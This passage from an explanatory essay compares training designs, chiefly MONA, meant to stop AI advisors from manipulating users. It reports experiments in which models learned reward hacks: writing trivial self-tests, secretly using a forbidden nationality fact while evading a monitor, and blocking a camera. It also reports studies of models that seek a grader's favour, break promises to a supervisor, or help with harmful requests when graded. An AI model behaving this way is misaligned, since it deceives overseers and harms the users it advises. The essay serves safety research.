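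A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more opportunity for reward hacking, but not always. In a small example from *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the best path and earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the other path and ends with −91. An agent with a horizon of M steps can also carry out a reward hack longer than M steps if the early stages happen to score well within the horizon. Setting M therefore cannot guarantee that an agent will avoid reward hacks of a particular length.

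### Ordinary human feedback

MONA closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people typically rate a chatbot's responses one at a time. Lindner told Filan that this is already "kind of MONA". A chatbot trained this way gets no reward for saying something now that will help a later response get a higher rating.

The difference is clearer for agents that work for hours or days. A developer could let an agent work on a research problem for a day and reward the final result. Under MONA, the agent might instead work for an hour, and an overseer would then judge whether its approach was promising. MONA can also include rewards from the environment, such as a reward when a program passes its tests, as long as they arrive within the horizon.

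Human-feedback training can use a rating that a user gives after following the advice, but MONA's approval must not depend on how things turned out. After ChatGPT became too flattering, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is the opposite of MONA's approach. Because MONA's approval cannot use later results to detect flattery, Farquhar and colleagues would address it by helping overseers judge individual responses better.

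Rating each step is not enough to make a method myopic. Developers also use step-by-step ratings in process supervision, which rewards an AI for the way it reaches an answer. Lindner says the term once often meant the same thing as MONA, but now usually refers to training that adds up the rewards from all the steps. In the job example, that total favoured the warnings.

### A reply, a conversation or a month of advice

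Before using MONA, a developer has to decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. They recommend steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in one step. Within those limits, larger steps leave more room for useful strategies. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He would also test how well overseers judge work of different lengths.

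For an advisor, the natural step is a single reply. The overseer can read all of it, and the advisor gains nothing by preparing the user for a later message. But some good replies also lay the groundwork for later ones. For example, a question about the user's savings may seem irrelevant to her job offers until the advisor uses the answer, so the overseer has to recognize the question's purpose when the advisor asks it.

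If the step is a whole conversation, the overseer can see what the question led to, but the advisor can also learn to plan across its replies. It might first draw out the user's worries about change, then present her current job as the answer to them. The transcript would make staying look like the obvious choice, and the overseer would not see the conversation the user might have had with a more neutral advisor.

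If one of the user's offers expires after a week, a month-long step is too long by Lindner's standard. The advisor can talk her out of the offer, and she will have lost it for good before anyone judges the advice.

If the developer scores a forecast a year later and uses that score as the immediate reward, the training step lasts a year, and the advisor again gains by making the user's year predictable. To keep the step short, an overseer must judge the forecast as soon as the advisor gives it, by whether it is reasonable. MONA therefore gives up training on real outcomes, which a counterfactual oracle still learns from in its erased episodes.

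### Who approves

Having the user approve the advice rewards the advisor for pleasing her, even though she seems the obvious choice because she knows her own circumstances and has to live with the result. Her opinion is part of the present state, which the advisor still has an incentive to control. If the step is one reply, the advisor gains nothing by changing what she will believe next month, but it does gain by making her feel good about what she has just read. The customers in Liang and colleagues' shop grew more satisfied in this way while their purchases got worse.

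A third party, such as a careers counsellor, could judge each reply before seeing how the user reacts. The advice could then no longer affect the reward by changing the user's beliefs, so the advisor would have no incentive to change them. It would instead have an incentive to impress the counsellor, who may be harder to flatter than the user because the advice is about someone else's life, but who also knows less about that life.

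The facts he doesn't know could matter a great deal. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is when a particular person acts on it, given her circumstances and vulnerabilities. Advice to leave a job could be sensible for someone with a year's savings but dangerous for someone whose visa depends on her employer.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) measured the effect of missing context in real conversations from four countries. It scored each conversation once in isolation and once alongside lasting health information that the user had revealed earlier. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk in isolation became high-risk with the added information, while only 6 to 10 percent of those rated high-risk became low-risk. Overall, the added information raised the share rated high-risk by a factor of 1.35 to 1.64. An overseer who saw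 only the conversation would therefore tend to approve too much, and training would reinforce some of the harmful advice.

If the user agrees, the developer could give the overseer a profile of her. If the advisor writes this profile in the same step as its recommendation, it can earn approval by describing her in a way that makes the recommendation look right. Records from before the conversation, or an account in her own words, would be safer.

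Expert approval is also expensive. Judging 1,000 consultations a day at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, the full working day of 21 counsellors. A developer would probably train a model on counsellors' judgments of a sample and use it to predict their approval of the rest. The advisor could then earn reward by exploiting the model's mistakes as well as the counsellors'. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, has begun to test learned approval of this kind in a small simulated world.

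## Tests and failures of far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three artificial tasks in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a multi-step reward hack. In two of them, a language model wrote a text in the first step and relied on it in the second. Ordinary training and MONA gave the same reward for each step. They differed only in that ordinary training let the second reward shape what the model learned to do in the first step. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the planning horizon, not from better supervision.

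### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first task, the model has to solve a short programming problem, and the developer is assumed to have no reliable way to check the solution. The model therefore first writes ten tests, each stating what the program should return for a particular input. It then writes the program and is scored on the share of these tests that the program passes, minus a penalty for length. A separate language model rates the tests, with instructions to check that each one is valid and correct, but not whether the ten together cover the problem.

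The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2024. It already solved such problems too well to improve much, so they told it to act as a bad programmer, and training then had to overcome that instruction. They trained on 649 problems and ran each method with ten random seeds.

Over the first 300 to 400 training steps, the programs improved under both methods. By about step 500, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. They did well on the model's own tests and badly on tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

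The reward helps to explain the drift towards easy tests, because the rating of the tests counted only a tenth as much as passing them. Suppose easier tests halve the model's rating but raise the share it passes from half to all. The model loses 0.05 of reward from the rating and gains 0.5 from passing, so ordinary training favours easier tests. MONA removes that incentive by training the test-writing step on the rating alone.

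It is less obvious why MONA avoided easy tests, since an easy test can be perfectly correct. When Filan raised this, Lindner said that the rating model probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded only correctness. Lindner thinks that MONA would then push the model neither towards easy tests nor away from them, so the model's initial habits would determine which it wrote. MONA's success here thus depended on an overseer that slightly preferred the better first step without understanding the hack. Lindner considers that a fair model of a human overseer, but the experiment does not show how often human overseers would have the right preference.

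### Loan decisions and a forbidden fact

In the second task, the model summarizes a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. Another language model monitors the summary and penalizes any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would help predict the rewarded answer. They first marked an application for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded her expenses, then reversed the answer for a random 30 percent of applications. Finally, they made every applicant marked for acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore always matched the rewarded answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time.

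The model received 1 for the rewarded answer and −1 for the other. A model that judged by finances alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Across five seeds, MONA reached roughly that level and ordinary training went well beyond it. Yet the monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 under both methods. When the researchers switched only the nationality in each application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA model's score hardly moved.

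In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality, and ordinary training still taught the model to use it. They think the model probably tended to avoid the subject before this training. A monitor that flags nothing is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, even if nobody has trained the model against that monitor.

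Filan asked why the MONA model's summaries were useful, given that nothing rewarded it for including the relevant facts. Lindner replied that each application held only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything. He would expect worse results with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also judged whether a summary contained the facts needed for the decision. An advisor usually faces this harder task of selecting a few points from everything it could tell a user, so its overseer must be able to recognize a good selection.

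### Blocking the camera

The third task takes place on a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in or after 50 moves. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. It can get both boxes in by blocking the camera's view with one, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves, so this strategy always earns more than pushing in one box if the agent has time to finish it.

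Because this world is small, the researchers could vary how many moves ahead the agent optimized, from 1 to 50. For approval, they used the score that a well-behaved expert, which pushes in only one box, could expect to earn from the position the agent had reached. With a horizon of one move, which is MONA, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the trick takes few moves and eventually from nearly all.

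Random errors in the approval did less damage than Lindner had expected. Agents with unreliable approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, because they had to make up for the overseer's mistakes by looking ahead. But horizons of roughly 5 to 15 moves were still long enough for the task and too short for the hack, though this range narrowed as the approval got worse.

Random errors in an overseer's approval are fairly harmless because they rarely favour the same bad plan twice. But a careers counsellor who always prefers security to higher pay would make the same mistake with every user, and training could reinforce it. Lindner told Filan that it is an open question whether consistent biases would sometimes reward the first step of a hack, though he expects they would not. If the overseer's bias only makes the agent less competent, a slightly longer horizon may correct it.

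The safe horizon also depends on the length of the hack. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the horizon could safely be longer when it needed more. Developers of a real advisor would not know how many messages the shortest harmful plan takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to teach a new network the task. MONA therefore does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

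### A learned overseer

The expert in the camera task was ideal because the researchers could write down exactly what they wanted. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

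| Training method | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data released with the original experiments, so they are not an independent replication. The figures for learned approval come from the best of Heath's own runs, most of which used a single seed. That run's 1,536 steps are enough for only about 30 full-length episodes.

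The absence of hacking after so little training is weak evidence because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A million steps might teach it the task or teach it to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. This uncertainty matters for any advisor trained on a model of counsellors' judgements, because the advisor would get far more training than Heath's agent did.

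### When approval comes from playing out the result

The failure most relevant to advisors appeared in the loan task when the researchers stopped using a model's rating of each summary as the approval. They gave the summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, which decided on the loan. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The hack returned under this arrangement, even though the model that writes the summary could no longer coordinate with its later self. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the applicants' nationalities, the frozen model's decisions changed, although nobody had trained it to look for nationality. The first model had learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to the rewarded answer.

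The original experiment with ordinary training had begun similarly. At first, the trained model was little better than a frozen one at making decisions from the trained model's summaries, and it learned to read them better only later. Influencing a reader that had not learned the scheme was apparently easier to learn than coordinating with one that had.

A developer could easily recreate this failure with the job advisor by approving a January message whenever a simulated user's year then matches the December forecast. Training would favour whatever wording makes the simulated user predictable, even though the advisor received no reward for its later messages.

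None of the MONA experiments involved an advisor talking to a person, or to a simulated person whose beliefs and wishes could change. The experiment with the frozen loan officer comes closest, since one model's text influenced another's decision. Heath suggests content recommendation as a future test, because a recommender can increase engagement by gradually changing what people like. Heath expects the main difficulty to be building an approval signal that reflects value to the user and not just engagement.

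### Manipulation within a single step

MONA cannot prevent a hack that is rewarded immediately. In the programming task, models sometimes wrote reasonable tests and then a program that listed the expected answer to each one. The length penalty suppressed this because such programs are long. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are generally easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, because an overseer has less to examine.

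That argument is more convincing for programs than for advice. Someone can check whether a program solves the problem by running it on new inputs, but a flattering reply may contain no false statement to detect. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations that mostly lasted one or two turns, so training each reply separately would probably have left much of the incentive in place.

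An overseer may also foresee that a plan will succeed without foreseeing its methods. Filan gave the example of an AI that hands a task to another optimizer, such as a company or a computer program. The job advisor could do this on a small scale by telling the user to let an automated service manage her applications. Forbidding such recommendations would be difficult because almost anything can act as an optimizer, including a friend whom the user asks for help. Lindner agreed that approval has to avoid this problem and said he had no general method for doing so.

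MONA also does little about goals that a model acquires elsewhere in training. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a settled character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. The network that started out blocking the camera stopped because blocking earned it less reward. But if an advisor's earlier training had left it with a tendency to discourage risk, and its overseer liked cautious and bold advice equally, MONA would not penalize that tendency.

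### The price of understandable plans

An agent trained with MONA generally earns less of the reward its developer measures, because it doesn't optimize total reward. This was no loss in the three main experiments, where the extra reward came from writing trivial tests, using a forbidden fact and blocking a camera. But the researchers had chosen tasks in which the highest-scoring plan was bad. When the measured reward is accurate, earning less of it means performing worse.

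Training on an overseer's approval discourages good plans that the overseer can't understand. Suppose an advisor could learn from thousands of careers that people in one small trade do better in the long run if they first take a pay cut. A counsellor who sees no reason for the pay cut will rate that advice poorly, so training will steer the advisor away from it. The counsellor would also rate a harmful recommendation poorly if it made no sense to him.

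Developers would sometimes accept this drawback for no benefit, because ordinary training does not always lead agents to the hack. Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. The agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training they tried various ways of coordinating but eventually settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The team suspects that the training set-up was at fault and treats the result as inconclusive.

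Training on one step at a time saves some computation, but Lindner told Filan that producing the approval probably takes more resources than this saves. However, rewarding good first steps directly can help an agent explore, and in some experiments this made learning more efficient.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify the loss of performance. Developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, so better monitoring should come first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to find them all. They warned that training a model against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

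No laboratory is publicly known to have adopted MONA for its agents since then, although ordinary human-feedback training already resembles it. In 2025 Lindner said the project's main unfulfilled hope was a very realistic demonstration. When the work began, training language models over many turns was so difficult that more ambitious versions of the tasks failed even with ordinary methods. He expected such training to be much easier by the time of the interview. Heath's pilot returned to the small board with the camera, so no one has yet measured how much performance a useful product would lose by using MONA.

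### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had questioned the whole approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). He first argued that having to judge actions by their predicted results is a severe handicap. Anyone who knows the rules can see who has won a game of Go, but judging each move as it is played takes an expert. It is also easier to judge a speech after the audience has reacted, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Ngo expected that an overseer who couldn't observe results would need to be more intelligent than the agent.

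One reply is that a team of experts with AI assistants may know more than the agent they are judging. As Ngo accepts, prediction is also unavoidable for plans that take decades, because developers can't wait that long to train a system.

Ngo also showed that short-sighted training is mathematically equivalent to a kind of ordinary training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, let s′ be the next state, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. Now define a new reward,

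R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_{a′} M(s′, a′),

where the last term is the highest approval available at the next step. An agent that maximizes the discounted total of R chooses the same actions as an agent that maximizes M one step at a time. For any short-sighted training, there is therefore a far-sighted version with the same best behaviour.

In the job example, the overseer gave 0.80 to the fair comparison and 0.70 to the warnings about new employers. Suppose one more message follows, with no discount, and the warnings would raise the highest approval available for that message from 0.90 to 0.95. The new reward in January is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 for the fair comparison and 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 for the warnings. Adding the approval for the last message brings the totals back to 0.80 and 0.70, so the advisor gains nothing by making that message easier to approve.

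Ngo concludes that short-sighted training does not by itself produce short-sighted thinking. An agent rewarded for actions that a far-sighted overseer likes may have to work out where those actions lead, and so may learn to plan. Ngo is right, so developers cannot assume that a MONA agent is unable to scheme. But this doesn't make MONA pointless, because ordinary training doesn't normally set rewards by subtracting the best approval available at the next step. It adds up rewards for tests passed or forecasts that came true, and those totals reward an agent for preparing a later hack. A developer who already has approval ratings also has no need to convert them this way, since that only makes the agent work out again which action earned what.

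The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot interfere with its own training. Ngo thought an agent was unlikely to do this by accident, since one exploring at random would almost never discover how to alter the code that rewards it. An agent that did alter the code would probably already have wanted to, so short-sighted training would come too late. The programming experiment is some evidence against this view, because the ordinarily trained model weakened its own evaluation gradually, starting with tests that were only slightly narrow. But Ngo had in mind an agent breaking into the training software, which is far harder than writing easy tests.

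### Manipulating an overseer's forecast

Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer approves each paragraph according to how good the finished book is likely to be. The AI's planned book contains propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer judges the opening paragraph by imagining the rest of the book, and approves it because the imagined propaganda sways them, so the AI has manipulated the overseer before writing any of the propaganda.

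Ngo answers the objection that no overseer could imagine a book in such detail by arguing that an overseer who can't foresee details also can't reward good plans that depend on them. In building a rocket, for example, an early decision about nuts and bolts may make sense only because of a component added months later. If so, foresight good enough to train a very capable agent would also expose the overseer to manipulation.

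Lindner agreed, when Filan put the novel example to him, that a manipulative plan could in principle win the most approval. He doubted that training would find one, since the example starts with an AI that already plans to manipulate. Filan then proposed a story that requires no such plan. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer foresees feeling good and approving of the result, and so approves now. Training then favours slightly stronger chemicals, step by step. Lindner did not object to the logic of this story but questioned how likely it was.

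He did point out an advantage of judging in advance. A person who foresees that she will approve of a drug after taking it can still be suspicious, because she hasn't taken it yet. Similarly, a counsellor in January may foresee that the user will be content in December because she never looked seriously at her other offers, and he can reject the message for that reason. By December the user may sincerely say she is glad she stayed.

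### Foresight against hindsight

Ngo suggested a compromise he called semi-myopia. The overseer waits until the whole course of events is known and then rates each action separately. This gives the overseer more evidence, but Ngo acknowledged that it also leaves more room for manipulation. The agent's actions along the way may have led the overseer to like the result.

Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight relies on the same kind of evidence, and it greatly reduced bad purchases in their shopping task. Farquhar and colleagues object that simulated hindsight fixes flattery, a single-step problem, in a way that encourages multi-step hacks. As an example, they cite the return of hacking with the frozen loan officer. For very capable systems, they would keep judging advice in advance and address flattery by giving overseers better tools.

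The two sets of results are compatible because the outcomes measure different things in each task. In the shop, hindsight revealed facts that the chatbot could not change. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers had forbidden, so playing out the decision carried that fault into the summary. Hindsight is dangerous when the score rewards the wrong thing, as in the loan task, or when the advice can change what is being scored, as in the job forecast.

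Overseers can sometimes get the missing facts without waiting. An overseer with access to the chatbot's table of features would have immediately caught a false claim about a television. Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on shopping advice, so it is unclear whether a well-informed overseer would work as well as simulated hindsight there.

Other facts emerge only with time, such as whether a new employer treats people well. A counsellor can learn about these from the experiences of earlier employees and use that knowledge to judge new advice. But if he learns mainly from the advisor's past users, he may notice that those warned about new employers later reported being content, and start to approve of such warnings. The effects of old messages would then gradually shape the approval of new ones, even though no message would be rated on its own results.

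## The three designs applied to one advisor

As before, the user with the job offers stays in her present job with probability 0.6 after plain advice and 0.95 after warnings that omit the new employers' higher pay. The advisor chooses both what to say about the offers and what probability to state. This gives four possible answers, with the following average squared errors.

| What the advisor says | Forecast that she stays | Loss under outcome scoring | Loss under hidden scoring or a path-specific objective |
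|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| Plain comparison | 0.95 | 0.3625 | 0.3625 |
| Warnings | 0.60 | 0.1700 | 0.2400 |
| Warnings | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.3625 |

Outcome scoring favours the warnings whatever forecast accompanies them. Hidden scoring counts only erased episodes, in which she stays with probability 0.6. A path-specific objective gives the same figures if the designer takes silence as the default and treats everything about her as delicate. Under both of these designs, a forecast of 0.95 loses 0.1225 more than a forecast of 0.6, so the advisor no longer gains by making her predictable.

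If the designer's model of users wrongly puts the default at 0.7, an advisor with a path-specific objective learns to forecast 0.7. Its loss for users who hear nothing rises from 0.24 to 0.25, but it still gains nothing by steering.

Leaving something off the list of delicate things does more damage. If the list covers her opinion of the offers but not the offers themselves, the advisor can stall until the offers expire, like the advisor that waited for the statistics course to fill up. If she then stays with probability 0.95, a forecast of 0.95 again has an expected loss of only 0.0475.

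### Text that the score ignores

The losses in the table's last column depend only on the forecast. If the advisor forecasts 0.6, it gets the same loss whether it writes the warnings or the plain comparison. Hidden scoring and the path-specific objective therefore make the advisor indifferent to steering, but they do not penalize it. A user who reads the warnings alongside an honest forecast of 0.6 may still turn down a better job.

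The model's earlier habits will largely determine what it writes there, but training can change the text by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average level changes in proportion to its covariance with success, which in training means reward. In one experiment, reward depended on answer quality, and the traits were merely correlated with quality. Traits with a positive correlation became more common, and those with a negative correlation became rarer. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

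Suppose a fifth of the job advisor's answers contain warnings, and those answers forecast 0.6 while the others forecast 0.7. The loss on hidden outcomes is 0.24 for answers with warnings and 0.25 for the others. The covariance between warnings and reward is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0016, which is small but positive, so training makes warnings more common even though they don't improve the score. Once every answer forecasts 0.6, training stops favoring warnings, but the score does nothing to reverse their spread.

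The developer could show users only the number, which would eliminate the warnings but also every useful explanation. If the developer keeps the explanations, somebody has to judge them.

### Two counsellors

In the earlier MONA example, the overseer gave the fair comparison 0.80 and the warnings 0.70. Suppose this overseer is a careers counsellor who has read the offer letters and noticed that the warnings omit the higher pay. Training then makes the warnings rarer, so in this case MONA penalizes steering rather than just removing the reward for it.

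Now suppose the counsellor sees only the conversation. He doesn't know that the other jobs pay more, and he has watched several clients regret a hasty move. He rates the warnings 0.85 and the fair comparison 0.75. MONA then trains the advisor to steer, even though the reward doesn't depend on any later outcome.

If a share x of the ratings comes from counsellors who have read the letters, the fair comparison has an average advantage of

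0.10x − 0.10(1 − x) = 0.10(2x − 1),

which is positive when x exceeds one half. But an informed majority may not be enough, because the advisor can treat users differently. If counsellors see the letters only when users upload them, the advisor can earn the highest ratings by comparing the offers fairly for those users and warning everyone else. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to discriminate in a similar way when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies.

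Giving every counsellor the letters would expose the missing salary but not necessarily a slanted tone. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When only her nationality was changed, to English, the summary stressed how little disposable income she had. A job advisor could likewise state both salaries correctly but make one job sound reckless. A counsellor reading a single reply might not notice, but comparing replies to similar users could reveal the pattern.

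### Payoffs, requirements and costs

The designs remove different payoffs, and each needs information that another may not.

| | Hidden scoring | Path-specific objective | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff removed | Making the scored outcome easier to predict | Changing anything the designer has listed as delicate | Preparing the user for a reward at a later step |
| Payoff left | Manipulating the scorer, or influencing later questions if the advisor plans beyond the episode | Steering through anything left off the list, or exploiting errors in the learned estimate of reward | Making the present reply look better to the overseer than it is |
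| What the designer must know | How a program can measure the outcome, and how to keep the answer from affecting it | What is delicate, how it would develop by default and how it affects the reward | What a good reply looks like in advance, and how long a step can safely last |
| Usefulness lost | Some users get no answer, training data arrive slowly, and forecasts describe people who have not read them | The advisor earns nothing for beneficial changes in whatever the designer has listed | The advisor learns fewer good plans that the overseer cannot understand |
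| Most suitable setting | Frequent forecasts with measurable results, where a missing answer does little harm | Recommendations for which the designer has a good model of users and accidental influence is unlikely to hurt them | Open-ended advice that a well-informed third party can judge as it is given |

Hidden scoring is the best fit for forecasting the probability that she keeps her job, since most users can manage without a forecast. MONA is a better fit for discussing her offers, provided the counsellor has the relevant facts. A path-specific objective would be hard to apply there because the designer would have to predict how her wishes would develop without the discussion. It might work better for ranking job advertisements, where the service can model users' interests from many quick responses.

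### Choosing between versions

All three designs govern the reward used to train an advisor. A company can undo their protection after training if it chooses which version to release based on how many users stay subscribed or say they are satisfied.

Suppose a developer trains ten versions with hidden scoring, tries each on a tenth of its users and keeps the one with the best retention after a month. The versions forecast equally well, but some give more warnings, and worried users tend to come back. Suppose also that the warning rate and retention are normally distributed across versions, with a correlation of 0.3. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner's warning rate will be on average about 0.46 standard deviations above the mean (0.3 × 1.54). Twelve monthly rounds, each starting from the last winner and producing the same variation,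 would raise the warning rate by about 5.5 of the original standard deviations.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a behavioural selection model to reason about such effects. In this model, patterns in an AI's thinking become common to the extent that they cause their own selection. A tendency to worry users can therefore spread even if no version of the advisor plans to increase retention. Over a few rounds, even a coincidental correlation with being selected might be enough to spread it.

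User ratings can also outweigh hidden scoring if the developer adds them to the training reward. With 1 percent of answers erased, forecasting 0.95 instead of 0.6 lowers the advisor's expected score by 0.1225 × 0.01 = 0.001225 per consultation. Suppose the more confident forecast raises satisfaction by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exaggerating then increases the total reward if satisfaction has a weight above about 0.025. Dividing the hidden score by the erasure probability would raise that threshold to 2.45. This would help keep the forecast accurate but wouldn't discourage the warnings in the accompanying text, which the hidden score still doesn't penalize.

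A company could instead use retention and complaints only to reject its worst version. Under the assumptions above, dropping the version with the lowest retention out of ten would raise the average warning rate among the rest by about 0.05 standard deviations, a ninth of the effect of keeping only the one with the highest retention. Consequence-invariant training would rule out even this. But a developer who followed that rule strictly could not use evidence of harm to choose a safer version, so many companies would probably accept the weaker selection pressure.

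A developer could also choose between versions using methods drawn from the designs, though each method would share its design's weaknesses. A developer using MONA could compare versions by counsellors' ratings of individual replies. One using path-specific objectives could estimate what retention would have been if users' attitudes had followed their default course, as Farquhar and colleagues did with clicks in the simulated news service.

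### Models that aim to please the grader

A model may also learn a goal that its designers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader (whatever process scores the model's outputs) rewards. In training, a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions.

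To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader valued completing a task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in behaviour between the copies measured how much the grader's supposed wishes affected them.

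They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities and had no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the documents said the grader wanted completion and 24 percent when they said it wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in harmless matters such as quotation marks, though the trend varied in strength.

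Training that explicitly taught cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues found that it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. These results concern coding and promises, and none of the models was advising a person. But they show that two models trained on the same tasks can behave very differently if they have different beliefs about what earns reward.

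In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. The difference might come from the models, their training or how each study applied the test, so developers cannot assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking at a similar rate.

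One theory is that varied training tasks help reward-seeking spread. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a habit such as trying to please the grader can earn reward in many environments, while more specialized habits work in fewer. Greater variety can then make reward-seeking dominant even if it was initially very rare. In the model, each tenfold drop in the habit's initial probability multiplies the variety needed for it to dominate by a roughly constant factor.

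Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a broader group of models that aim at whatever gets their behaviour selected. Such a model might follow the training reward at first but try to increase subscriptions if it believed retention decided which version survived. A schemer, which seeks selection only to serve some other long-term goal, needs extra reasoning that training might not preserve. The argument makes fitness-seeking plausible but doesn't show that a model trained to advise people would develop it.

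*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a way to measure such pressures. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, describes mathematically why traits become more or less common in training, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. For the job advisor, such measurements might help show whether warnings spread because counsellors like them or only because they accompany good forecasts. In the first case, the developer should give counsellors better information. In the second, the developer could weaken the correlation by adding training examples that combine good forecasts with plain advice.

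The three designs offer only partial protection against unintended goals. A reward-seeking oracle will forecast honestly while it believes that accuracy on hidden answers earns reward, but it might start steering if it came to believe that the company rewarded retention. A reward-seeking MONA advisor might write to please the counsellor even when it knows that the user needs something else. Either advisor could still have an excellent training record.

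Such behaviour is also hard to test for. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to hacking or grading, but it would help with harmful requests when the prompt said that a grader would score it and the grader was visible. Developers should therefore test an advisor both in ordinary conversations and in ones that look like graded tasks, since either set alone could miss the steering.

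### People who expect an AI to predict them

An advisor can influence a user even if it has no incentive to do so and she never reads its forecast. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested this with 1,305 people in four online studies. Their main task came from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The contents were already fixed when people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. People who expected the prediction to match their choice could still reason that they would get $3 by taking only the second box and $1 by taking both.

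In the first study, 41 percent of participants gave up the certain dollar when an AI supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, 42 to 45 percent gave it up with an AI and 15.3 percent with a random process. Across both studies combined, the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70.

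About 43 percent of people in the AI groups gave up the dollar. If the second box always held $3, people who took both boxes would earn $4, so average earnings would fall by 0.43/4, or 10.7 percent. If it was always empty, they would earn only $1, and average earnings would fall by 42.9 percent. The percentages differ because the possible payment differs, while each person who took one box gave up exactly a dollar in either case.

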